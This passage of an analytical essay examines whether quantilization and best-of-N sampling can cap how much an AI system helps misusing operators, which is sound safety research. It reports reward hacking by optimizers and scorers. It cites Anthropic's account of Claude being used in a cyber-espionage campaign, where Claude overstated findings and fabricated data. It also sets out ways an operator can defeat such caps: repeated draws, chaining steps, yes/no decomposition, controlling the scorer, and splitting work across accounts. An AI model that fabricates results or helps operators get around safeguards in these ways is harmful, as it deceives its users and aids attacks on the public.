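These estimation problems are all worst for the operator's own actions, the only base in the example that limits uplift. A developer can collect the work of millions of people, but may have only a few pages from a particular operator, and probably no record of them attempting the harmful task. An ordinary model would fill the gap with patterns learned from other people. For the amateur in the example, that could raise h from 1 in 100,000 towards the public's 1 in 20,000, or higher if the operator has submitted a specialist's work as their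 own. A pessimistic imitator wouldn't fill the gap this way, but with so little evidence about the person, it would ask for help most of the time.

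## Does the limit hold when the system is used many times?

Even if the developer has the intended base distribution and an accurate estimate of h, the limit h/q covers only a single draw, and most people use an AI system more than once. An operator can repeat a request, assemble a long project from separate draws, or run many copies of the system at once. Each draw satisfies the harm bound, but the combined harm can far exceed what the bound allows for one draw.

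### Asking for the same thing again

If one human action in 10,000 accomplishes a harmful task and q is 0.01, each draw succeeds 1 percent of the time. When the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of n draws succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That comes to 63 percent for 100 draws and 99 percent for 500. Rarer harms take longer to reach, but the chance still climbs.

| Success per draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 500 draws |
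|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

An operator who can recognize success and keeps the best of k outputs has in effect lowered q to q/k. The operator can choose an action only if it appears in at least one of the k draws, and the chance of that is at most k times its chance in one draw, so at most k × D(a)/q. With 100 draws, a q of 0.01 becomes an effective 0.0001. In the example, a quantilizer with a q of 0.0001 would always succeed, while the operator who makes 100 draws at a q of 0.01 succeeds 63 percent of the time, because some batches of 100 contain several successes and others contain none.

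A developer can use the same arithmetic to choose q for a given number of draws. To keep the total expected harm of k draws within 100 times that of one human action, the developer has to set q to at least k/100. Twenty draws require a q of at least 0.2, and a hundred require a q of 1, which is pure imitation. The developer could also limit draws by returning the same output whenever somebody repeats a request, but the operator can reword the request or open another account.

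The formula for n draws can overstate the danger. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that when the success rate varies from one problem to the next, the formula gives only an upper limit. Suppose the 1 percent is an average over two equally common kinds of task, one where each draw succeeds 2 percent of the time and one where no draw ever does. The chance that at least one of a hundred draws succeeds is then 43 percent, and no number of draws can raise that chance above 50 percent.

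Real models show this pattern. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a language model repeatedly attempt a set of real software problems. It solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 15.9 percent chance of success, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

This should not reassure a developer much, though, because Bay and Yearick report that repeated attempts at the same problem are close to independent. If the system can sometimes do an operator's task, each new attempt therefore has about that task's usual chance of success, even after earlier attempts have failed.

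### When can the operator tell which output works?

One working plan among 100 is useful only to an operator who can find it. An operator who can't tell the plans apart and picks one at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, the same as with a single draw. Voting, a common way to combine a model's answers, returns the most frequent answer, so it would hardly ever pick a plan that appears once in a hundred draws.

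Recognizing success is easy where a reliable check exists. Bay and Yearick's examples are code with a test suite, a proof with a proof checker, and a number with an answer key. They consider such checks the exception. Without one, the operator may have to carry out each plan to see whether it works. Trying 100 combinations on a lock takes minutes, but if each plan takes a month, trying 100 takes more than eight years. If the first failure would bring the police, the operator gets one attempt, however many plans they have. Repeated use therefore raises the risk most for harms where a failed attempt sets the operator back little and nobody notices it.

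A fallible judge can recover much of the benefit of repeated attempts. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) gave a small model software problems to fix. A single attempt solved 67.0 percent of them, and a set of eight attempts contained a correct fix for 79.0 percent. A selector that chose from the eight using other models' criticism and comparisons, without seeing the final tests, reached 76.4 percent, or about four fifths of the possible gain. With a different model and a weaker selector, the share recovered was 24 percent, rising to 40 percent when the selector could see more of the surrounding code.

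Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that repeated votes can make a weak judge more reliable. If a judge picks the better of two candidates 54 percent of the time, their bound implies that a majority of about 940 independent votes is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. At 59 percent, about 185 votes are enough. But repeated votes don't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore models the correlation between repeated judgements, and it cites Brown's finding that voting and learned scores level off well below the share of problems for which a correct answer exists.

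A misusing operator who can't judge the plans might ask the quantilizer which of the 100 will work. A person guessing would be right one time in a hundred, so at q = 0.01 the system always picks the right plan, provided it can tell which one that is. Using h/q as the success rate already assumes that it can. An AI that predicts success well enough to give each draw a 1 percent chance could therefore also find the working plan for an operator with no expertise. An AI that predicts less well would be worse at picking the plan, but its 100 plans would also be less likely to include one that works.

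### How good steps add up to an extraordinary project

Repetition raises the odds in proportion to the number of draws. Chaining raises them much faster, as in the amateur's five-step task. People would produce all ten steps of a project from their own top tenth only about once in 10¹⁰ projects, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer that draws each step separately does so every time. The developer would need a q of about 0.63 at each step to keep a ten-step project within 100 times its base probability, and about 0.955 for a hundred steps, which is close to pure imitation.

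Taylor used a small example to show that quantilizing two decisions separately differs from quantilizing them together. In each of two games, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. With q = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. An agent that quantilizes the pair draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, such as 0.6 and 0.95.

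Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. People drawing at random would cause it once in 64 pairs. An agent that quantilizes the pair causes it 8 times as often, which the harm bound allows, but an agent that quantilizes each game separately causes it every time, or 64 times as often. The honest operator loses little by quantilizing the pair, since average winnings fall only from 1.875 to about 1.67, compared with 1 for pure imitation.

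Separate draws would be acceptable if the total harm were the sum of the harms from each game. Each game's expected harm would then be at most 8 times its base level, and so would the sum. Taylor invented a second example to show how badly this assumption can fail. A trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades happen to encode a dangerous AI, the computer launches it.

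Tossing a coin for each trade would produce that sequence with a probability of only one in 2 to the power of a million. But no trade in it is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so adding up the harms trade by trade would make the system seem at most twice as dangerous as the coin. Taylor used the case only to show that assuming harms add up can be dangerous, and noted that quantilizing each trade independently wouldn't lead to this outcome.

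With an honest trader, such a computer would exist only by a freak accident, but a misusing operator could set up something similar on purpose. They could ask for a plan one yes-or-no answer at a time and score each answer by whether it belongs to the best possible plan. If people would answer yes half the time, a system with q = 0.5 always gives the higher-scoring answer. A few thousand answers could spell out the whole plan, even though each was at most twice as likely as it would be from a human. This requires an AI that can work out the best plan internally, but the random draw doesn't restrain such an AI.

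### The chess exchange

Chess is a less contrived example. A player who finds the strongest move half the time would find it 40 times in a row in about one game in a trillion. A system that imitates this player with q = 0.5, and can tell which move is strongest, would play the strongest move 40 times in a row in every game, even though the player could easily have made each of those moves.

Kosoy discussed a version of this with a critic, who had asked whether an AI could become superhuman while passing only through positions that people recognize as good. The critic conceded that this seemed plausible for chess, where an engine could beat every player in a group using only moves that the group would approve of. But the players might misunderstand why the moves were good and see the game as a series of lucky surprises. The critic worried that an AI with better judgement could use such moves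 to steer towards an outcome that people would reject, and that repeated quantilization would do little to stop it.

Kosoy replied that her proposal gives the AI only the user's rating at the end of each short stretch, not a distant goal. The critic accepted the correction but said the proposal depends heavily on the user's ratings.

Kosoy's reply depends on the user being honest. A misusing operator has a distant goal and will rate each position by how much closer it brings them to that goal. Their own judgement limits them, because they can't steer toward the goal if they can't tell a promising position from a hopeless one. But Kosoy pointed out in the same discussion that a person who knows a move came from an exhaustive search can trust it without understanding it. Similarly, an operator who has learned to trust the AI's forecasts can adopt them as their own ratings, which weakens the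 limit.

An experiment with real chess games supports the idea that small improvements at each move add up. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate human games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. It did this with low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most probable moves more often. This isn't quantilization, because it doesn't rank moves by how much they help to win, but it shows that a system can outplay everyone it imitates without any training to win.

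Long chains require good judgement at every step. If one wrong step ruins a project and the system picks correctly 70 percent of the time, it completes ten steps less than 3 percent of the time. Accurate systems do better. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that the chance of failure is at most the sum of the error rates at each step, so a 1 percent error rate ruins at most a tenth of ten-step projects. Their proof assumes that useful steps are common enough to appear among the candidates, that the selector can recognize them, and that each one brings the solution closer. Much ordinary work lacks clear signs of progress, and harmful projects may lack them too.

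### Drawing the whole policy at once

The simplest remedy is to draw one policy for the whole project. The original harm bound then covers the project, however many steps it has. Carey does this for tasks with several steps, treating a complete way of playing a game as one action and scoring it on the whole game.

Drawing a single policy for each project protects the public only if the developer can recognize all the parts of a project and hold the operator to the policy drawn for it. With an honest operator, the developer only has to decide how long a project lasts. A hostile operator has reason to make that hard to determine, and can divide the work among several conversations or several companies' systems, then combine the results themselves. If they can abandon a disappointing policy and start again, each restart gives them another draw.

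Carey mentions that Everitt and colleagues (2017) had analysed quantilization for ergodic problems with many steps. Roughly speaking, these are problems where the agent can always get back to where it was, as in a game that starts over after every loss. That assumption doesn't suit the harms that matter most in misuse, because nobody can reverse them.

### Kosoy's quantilal control

Kosoy's quantilal control tries to protect long projects without treating each one as a single indivisible choice. It applies to Markov decision processes with a fixed number of states. Kosoy assumes that hidden harm depends on which states the world passes through, and that the harm from each moment adds to the total, with later moments counting for less. The agent then chooses the policy that maximizes

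average reward − η × M.

M is the largest factor by which the policy makes any state more common than it is under a reference policy, such as a human's usual behaviour. The designer chooses η, which sets how heavily M counts against a policy.

This can protect against chaining if the states record enough. Suppose an amateur following the reference policy spends 1/100,000 of their time, weighted in this way, in the state where a harmful project is complete. A policy with an M of 100 can spend at most 1/1,000 of its time there, however many steps lead up to it.

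The stock-trading example shows what happens when the states record too little. If the state includes only the latest trade, there are two states, each occurring half the time. No policy can make either more than twice as common, so M never exceeds 2, even for the sequence of trades that encodes the dangerous program. If the state includes the whole file, the finished program is a separate state with a tiny base probability, so any policy that reliably reaches it has an enormous M.

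But recording the file requires more than 2 to the power of a million states. Kosoy proved that a computer can find a policy as close as desired to the best one in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* extends this to the exact best policy, under the same assumption that the weight on the future shrinks by a constant factor at each step. However, the problem's size includes the number of states, which doubles with every yes-or-no choice the state has to record.

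Both results also assume the transition probabilities are known. In a misuse case, the operator is part of the environment, so the developer would have to know how the operator will use each output. If the operator assembles the results on their own computer, the system can't observe the project's progress. Kosoy left for future work environments with hidden states and environments the agent must learn about as it goes.

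The operator can also weaken this penalty, like other penalties, by scaling up the rewards, so a developer worried about misuse would need to set a fixed upper limit on M.

### Speed and number of copies

Even a perfect limit on the skill of each action leaves speed and quantity unrestricted. Carey distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does what a human can do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which thinks better than any human. Carey expects projects that imitate human reasoning to deliver basically only the first kind, and counts this as a disadvantage. When the aim is to prevent misuse, excluding quality superintelligence is the purpose of the limit, but an operator can still do a great deal of damage with speed alone.

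Suppose a specialist needs a month for each attempt at a harmful task and succeeds one time in twenty, and a system performs the task exactly as well. If an operator runs 1,000 copies of the system, each ten times as fast as the specialist, the copies make 10,000 attempts a month and the operator can expect 500 successes. The specialist would need more than 800 years to make as many attempts. This can happen even when q is 1 and the competence cap holds throughout.

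This calculation assumes that the work happens entirely on computers and that there are enough separate opportunities for harm. If every attempt requires physical work by the operator or the same scarce equipment, running additional copies doesn't allow more attempts in the same time.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known account of AI multiplying attackers' labour. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against roughly 30 organizations, and the company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. In one phase, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Fortune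 (2025) quotes the company as saying that the work would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time" and that human hackers could not have matched the AI's peak rate, which was often several requests per second.

The campaign illustrates a kind of help that a limit on skill wouldn't remove, though it doesn't test quantilization because Claude is not a quantilizer. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks "trivial" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. He was frightened that the AI largely ran the coordination. A cap at the level of a skilled human would allow attacks that a professional considers trivial.

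Outsiders have had little way to check Anthropic's account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports security practitioners' complaints that the company released none of the technical traces others would need to identify the attack or verify the claims. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

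Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which are good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of how much the AI contributed. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the 90 percent figure was hard to accept and that existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. If she is right, the AI helped the group less than its share of the work suggests, because ordinary automation would have done part of that work. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also thought the account was probably overstated, but he was still concerned about the ability to scale up attacks.

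Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, so the attackers had to check every result it claimed. Running many copies therefore has the same problem as repeated use, because a thousand copies produce a thousand times as many claims to check.

More recent cases suggest that the labour advantage isn't confined to governments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that the GTG-1002 way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Some were individuals working alone who ran campaigns against several victims, which Anthropic believes would have required many skilled people a year earlier. These are again the company's own assessments, and it selected the cases for being notable rather than typical.

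Quantilization doesn't limit the number of draws, so the developer would have to do that separately. If each draw succeeds one time in 10,000, an operator who makes ten draws a day for a year has a 31 percent chance of at least one success. With one draw a day, the chance is under 4 percent. But a programmer may need thousands of draws for an ordinary day's work. A limit for each person also works only if the developer can tell when one operator is using many accounts.

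## Can the limit be built into today's language models?

A developer can approximate a quantilizer with an ordinary language model by drawing N answers to each request and returning the one that scores highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, requires no retraining of the language model, only a scorer, which is usually a second model that predicts how well people would like an answer. The language model supplies the base distribution and N corresponds to 1/q, so best-of-100 approximates a 0.01-quantilizer. The provider sends the operator only the highest-scoring of the 100 answers.

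### Why no answer becomes more than N times as likely

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-N returns a particular answer y, assuming that no two answers have the same score. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then F − G is D(y), the base probability of y. Best-of-N returns y when all N draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y. The probability of this is

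Fᴺ − Gᴺ = D(y) × (Fᴺ⁻¹ + Fᴺ⁻²G + … + Gᴺ⁻¹).

The bracket contains N terms, none larger than 1, so the probability is at most N × D(y). A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same cap, so the same harm bound holds with N in place of 1/q.

The two methods differ below the cap. A 0.01-quantilizer makes every answer in the top 1 percent 100 times as likely and drops the rest. With best-of-100, the increase shrinks gradually, from 100 times for the very best answer to about 37 times for one at the 99th percentile, and an answer at the 95th percentile becomes less likely than before.

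If a misusing operator's scorer ranks every success above every failure, and a single sample succeeds with probability h, best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − h)ᴺ, slightly less than the quantilizer's min(1, h/q). The table is for a harmful task with h = 1/1,000.

| N | Beats a single draw, at most | Divergence from the base, at most | Best-of-N succeeds at the harmful task | Quantilizer with q = 1/N succeeds |
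|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 1.4 nats | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 3.6 nats | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.9 nats | 63% | 100% |

The second column is based on another result by Beirami and colleagues, who show that best-of-N's answer outscores a single draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time. A provider that increases N from 10 to 100 raises the highest possible win rate by eight percentage points but makes a rare harm almost ten times as likely. Honest users with ordinary requests therefore lose little when N is small.

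The third column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. Earlier papers gave it as exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Even if best-of-N always returned the better one, the divergence would be only 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that N draws are unlikely to repeat one, as with long texts.

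Limiting divergence protects much less against misuse than limiting the increase in any action's probability to a factor of N. Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a million. Best-of-100 takes it at most once in 10,000 requests. But a system restricted only to a divergence of 3.6 nats, the bound for best-of-100, could take it about 30 percent of the time. This is possible because divergence is an average, so a single action can account for all of the divergence allowed.

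### When 1/q samples are too many

Best-of-N requires generating and scoring N answers for every request. That may be acceptable at q = 0.1, but at q = 0.0001 the provider must generate and score 10,000 answers to return one.

This problem came up in an early online exchange about Taylor's design. One participant suggested taking a batch of samples and ranking them by expected utility, provided q isn't too low, but conceded that evaluating so many could take a lot of computation. The other had in mind cases where even 1/q samples would be too slow, because we want the AI to carry out a real search. As an alternative, they discussed a contest in which one system acts and another bets on whether the action came from the AI or from the base distribution.

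For example, suppose the second system sees AI actions and human actions equally often. When it bets that an action came from the AI, it wins 1 point if it is right and loses 100 points if the action was human. It can gain points on average only by betting on kinds of action that the AI takes more than 100 times as often as people do. An AI that learns to prevent such gains therefore behaves like a 0.01-quantilizer, as far as the second system can detect.

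The participants recognized this qualification. It matters because Taylor's theorem covers every non-negative measure of harm, while the contest covers only harms that a system can learn to detect. A misusing operator would look for harmful plans that resemble ordinary work.

Other ways to use fewer samples each weaken the cap or make it approximate. A developer can choose the best of several candidates for each block of text instead of for the whole answer. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally gives a similar balance of reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples. But choosing from N candidates can make each block up to N times as likely, and these factors multiply across blocks. With ten candidates for each of five blocks, a particular answer can become up to 100,000 times as likely.

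Developers can also train a new model to produce in one draw what best-of-N would select. The extra computation then happens once, during training, instead of on every request. But the new model only approximates the selection, so the proof no longer guarantees a cap.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a shortcut for models whose training data includes rewards, such as recorded games with their scores. The developer asks the model for output whose reward falls in the top 5 percent. This takes one draw, but it relies on the model having learned correctly what such output looks like. It also requires training data with scores, which text from the internet seldom has.

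### What Carey's experiments found

Carey's 2019 experiments also avoided repeated sampling, by having agents learn from the best-scoring fraction q of recorded human play. In each task, the reward used to rank the play differed from what the designer wanted.

| Task | Human recordings | Reward given to the agent | What the designer wanted | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car between two hills | 901 | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
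| Hopping robot | 3,835 | Forward lean | Keep hopping forward | Leaned over and fell |
| Video pinball | 380 | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The optimizers were reinforcement learning agents that maximized the given reward. All three earned a lot of reward but did badly at the real task. Quantilizers did better at the real task in every case, although Carey's theory didn't guarantee this in any of them.

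Quantilizers compared less well with plain imitation. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat the imitator at hopping, but quantilizers with a larger q did barely better than the imitator. In the car and pinball tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but the results don't fully support this, since imitation was one of the baselines. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee, because the hidden part of its reward could only be a penalty.

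A shortage of data may explain some of this. The top 1 percent of recordings is about 38 runs for hopping but only nine for the car. A developer with a language model can generate as many samples as they can pay for, so this difficulty is specific to learning from a small set of human recordings.

The optimizers earned a lot of the specified reward, so they would satisfy a misusing operator who wants exactly that reward. The experiments don't show how a quantilizer would perform at a rare and difficult harmful task, since any of the players could make a simulated robot lean forward.

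### When the scorer makes mistakes

Best-of-N helps an operator only as far as the scorer correctly identifies the best answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that a larger N may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the scorer's errors, a problem called reward hacking. Several groups measured reward hacking in 2026.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a language model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each problem and used a scorer to pick one. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose and then fell. They also tried lowering the scores of unusual answers. To measure how unusual an answer was, they trained a small network to predict the scorer's internal representation of typical answers. When the prediction was far off, the answer was probably unlike those the scorer could score reliably.

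| Problems | Scorer alone: best accuracy at any N | Scorer alone: N = 512 | With penalty: best accuracy at any N | With penalty: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on arithmetic answers, so the other two rows also test whether the method carries over to other problems. On those two sets, picking the most typical answer without the scorer did better than either method in the table, which shows that using a poor scorer can be worse than using none. That approach reached 22.1 percent at N = 512 on the reasoning problems.

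Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why accuracy can rise and then fall. They treat best-of-N as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. When N is small, average scores decide the race, and correct answers usually win. When N is large, the extremes decide it, so the more widely scattered group wins. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, and the wrong answers have a lower average but a larger spread, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

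N = exp(d²/2s²),

where d is the gap between the averages and s is the difference between the standard deviations. With d = 1 and s = 0.3, this happens at about 260 samples. With s = 0.5, it happens at about seven.

They then scored the answers that Brown and colleagues had collected, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. So the decline isn't limited to one scorer or one kind of problem.

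Softer selection, which doesn't always take the top-scoring candidate, can help a little. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested it on a simulated robot arm in 60 cases. They added errors to the simulator that scored the candidate movements. With one kind of error and 75 candidates, the arm completed the task safely in 48.7 percent of attempts when it always took the top-scoring movement, and in 53.0 percent when it picked at random with higher scores exponentially more likely. With another kind of error the gain was about one percentage point, and no single degree of softness was best throughout.

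A developer can soften the selection by drawing 1,000 answers and picking one of the ten best at random, as a quantilizer would. This keeps the same cap as best-of-100, so no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base model. A single overrated answer then has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, but each request takes ten times as much computation.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that averaging several scorers also reduces reward hacking, as long as the scorers' errors cancel out on average. For example, averaging won't help if every scorer favours long answers.

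The success rates in the table of best-of-N odds are therefore upper limits for a misusing operator, because they assume a perfect scorer. With a bad enough scorer, more samples make success less likely. But a developer shouldn't rely on flawed scoring as a safeguard, because it also spoils honest requests, and the operator can use the same remedies as honest users. Yano and colleagues devised a rule for when to stop sampling that uses only the scores, so an operator who can't recognize a correct answer can still apply it. Flawed scoring also offers no protection when the operator can check answers reliably, as is possible for much software.

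### A deployed model is not a human base distribution

The cap of N is relative to the model that produces the samples, and companies don't usually sell a model that only predicts human text. After learning from text, the model goes through reinforcement learning. It produces answers, a scorer or an automatic check grades them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The finished model no longer estimates what people would write, even apart from the errors any learned model makes.

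Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million in human text, and training has made the skills behind it a thousand times as common. A provider who runs best-of-10 and estimates the risk from human text would expect at most one harmful answer in 100,000 requests, when the true rate is about one in 100. Training can also lower h by teaching the model to refuse, but selection for the operator's goal discards refusals first. To know the limit, the provider has to measure h on the finished model and again after every round of training.

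Reinforcement learning can also move a model much further than best-of-N can with any practical N. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, compare best-of-N with the best policy training could reach under a limit on divergence. In a simplified model where each word depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and rewards add up along the text, the two become alike for long answers, but only if N grows exponentially with length. If training moves the model by 0.05 nats per token, matching it on a 1,000-token answer would take e⁵⁰ samples, or about 5 × 10²¹.

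Actual training is less efficient than that theoretical optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared two common training algorithms with best-of-N on summarization and on giving safe answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful ones. With N up to 10,000, best-of-N reached close to the highest reward possible at each level of divergence, and both algorithms got much less. So a provider who limits divergence probably can't rely on best-of-N falling far short of the reward that the limit allows.

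Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. Some think it makes a model more likely to give the good answers that its base model would already produce somewhere in a large enough batch. If so, a trained model resembles the base model with a larger N, and a provider could estimate h by sampling the base model heavily. Others think it can teach the model to do things that no realistic number of base samples would contain, in which case the base model is a poor guide to what the trained one can do.

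A study of image generators supports the first view for some tasks. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, compared trained models with their base models on prompts for particular combinations of objects. They scored each model on the best of up to 128 images per prompt.

| Model | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.180 | 0.337 | 0.685 |
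| After standard reinforcement learning | 0.235 | 0.373 | 0.666 |
| After training aimed at the best of several images | 0.229 | 0.384 | 0.700 |

With one image per prompt, standard training helped less than drawing three extra samples from the base model. With 128 images per prompt, the base model did better than the trained one, because training had improved typical images but made excellent ones rarer.

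But the outcome depended on the task and the training method. Trained models stayed ahead at every N in drawing legible text, though their lead shrank, and their lead in matching people's preferences hardly changed. The method in the last row, which Wang and Ying designed to preserve the rare excellent images, stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Even where the base model overtakes a trained one at 128 images, training may still have added something, since the score averages over many prompts. Image generators may also be a poor guide to language models, which can learn long chains of reasoning.

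### Who controls the settings?

Best-of-N has four settings that matter for misuse: the number of samples, the scorer, the prompt and the model's weights. An operator who controls any one of them can loosen or remove the limit.

The most obvious thing for a provider to fix is the number of samples, N. But this achieves little if the provider also sells single samples cheaply, because the operator can buy a batch and choose among them itself. Displaying all the candidates and letting the user choose would have the same effect. Beirami and colleagues mention research that uses best-of-N to jailbreak models.

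Selecting among several answers can make harmful compliance rarer or more common, depending on who controls the scorer. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 20 percent of the time and refuses otherwise, and the system draws four answers and returns the one ranked highest. If the provider's scorer ranks compliance last, the system complies only when all four answers do, which happens 0.16 percent of the time. If the operator's scorer ranks compliance first, the system complies 59 percent of the time.

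This suggests a different use of best-of-N, in which the provider selects for safety and the operator has no say in the ranking. It could work well against requests that the scorer correctly flags as harmful. But the protection then depends on the provider's ability to recognize harm, which the quantilizer was supposed to make unnecessary, and the safeguard is only as accurate as the scorer. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that discarded every movement their faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining movement that made the most progress. With 5 candidates, 95 decisions were still unsafe. With 75 candidates, the number rose to 161, because the rule more often found an unsafe movement that the simulator had predicted to be safe.

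The prompt can undo a careful choice of N, as in the earlier example of asking for an extremely capable author. A provider could describe the author and let the operator fill in only the task, but the task description can also introduce expertise.

An operator who has a model's weights also controls the other three settings, so a company that publishes the weights can't build this limit into the model. Quantilization can restrain misuse only when a provider runs the model as a service, controls all four settings and counts the requests.

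### What honest users would give up

A provider that can enforce the limit still has to persuade people to use a restricted product. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a model which returns a single sample of what a good person would do is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Both outcomes are rare in the base distribution, and raising N makes them more likely. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

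The extra power is also expensive, because N samples supply log₂(N) bits of selection and each additional bit therefore doubles the cost. If one answer costs a cent, seven bits cost $1.28 per request and 20 bits cost more than $10,000. The post cites this poor return as the reason to doubt that quantilizing can compete with larger models. A commenter replies that the performance penalty might be avoidable, perhaps by training a student model on the selected outputs, and considers an unsafe base distribution the more serious problem.

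High prices alone wouldn't restrain misuse. Someone who wants a single harmful result may be willing to pay $10,000 for it, while an office that sends thousands of routine requests a day will resent paying even ten times the normal price. So the provider has to refuse to sell large values of N to anyone, including researchers with a good reason to want them.

The need for a human base distribution is the largest drawback. Much of what people pay for in current models comes from reinforcement learning, which moved those models away from human text. To limit a model relative to human behaviour, a provider would have to give up most or all of that training and offer customers a model whose output is closer to a random good attempt by a person. Customers who want more, and operators who intend misuse, can go to a competitor that sells an unrestricted model.

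## How much could a misusing operator do with skilled human help?

Even if a provider overcomes all these difficulties and the competence cap works perfectly, a misusing operator can still call on skilled help at any time. How dangerous that makes them depends on what they could do before.

### Who gains most from a specialist's help?

In the earlier task, a specialist succeeds one time in five and a novice one time in a thousand. Suppose the novice and the specialist each have time for one attempt, and an organization that employs ten specialists has time for ten. If they all use a system that performs exactly at the specialist's level, the novice's odds rise to the specialist's, as before, but the specialists also save half their time, so they can make twice as many attempts.

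| Operator | Success without AI | Success with AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |
| Specialist | 20% | 36% | 1.8 |
| Organization | 89% | 99% | 1.1 |

The specialist gains only labour, which a limit on skill doesn't reduce. The organization gains even less, because it could already make many attempts. A working cap would keep it from getting ability that none of its staff have and that it can't easily buy. The cap therefore removes the most benefit from operators who are already capable, while the novice keeps a 200-fold gain.

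The figures in the specialist's row are too low if the task needs more than one kind of expertise. Suppose a project has two parts from different fields, and a specialist gets the part in their own field right 90 percent of the time and the other part 1 percent of the time. Alone, they complete the project 0.9 percent of the time. With a system that works at a specialist's level in both fields, they complete it 81 percent of the time, which is 90 times as often. An organization gains less because it can employ a specialist from each field.

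The novice's row assumes that a novice can carry out whatever the system proposes. Experiments with novices suggest that they often can't, at least when the work is physical.

### What novices have achieved with AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that model a procedure with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use a language model.

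Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hurt performance, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

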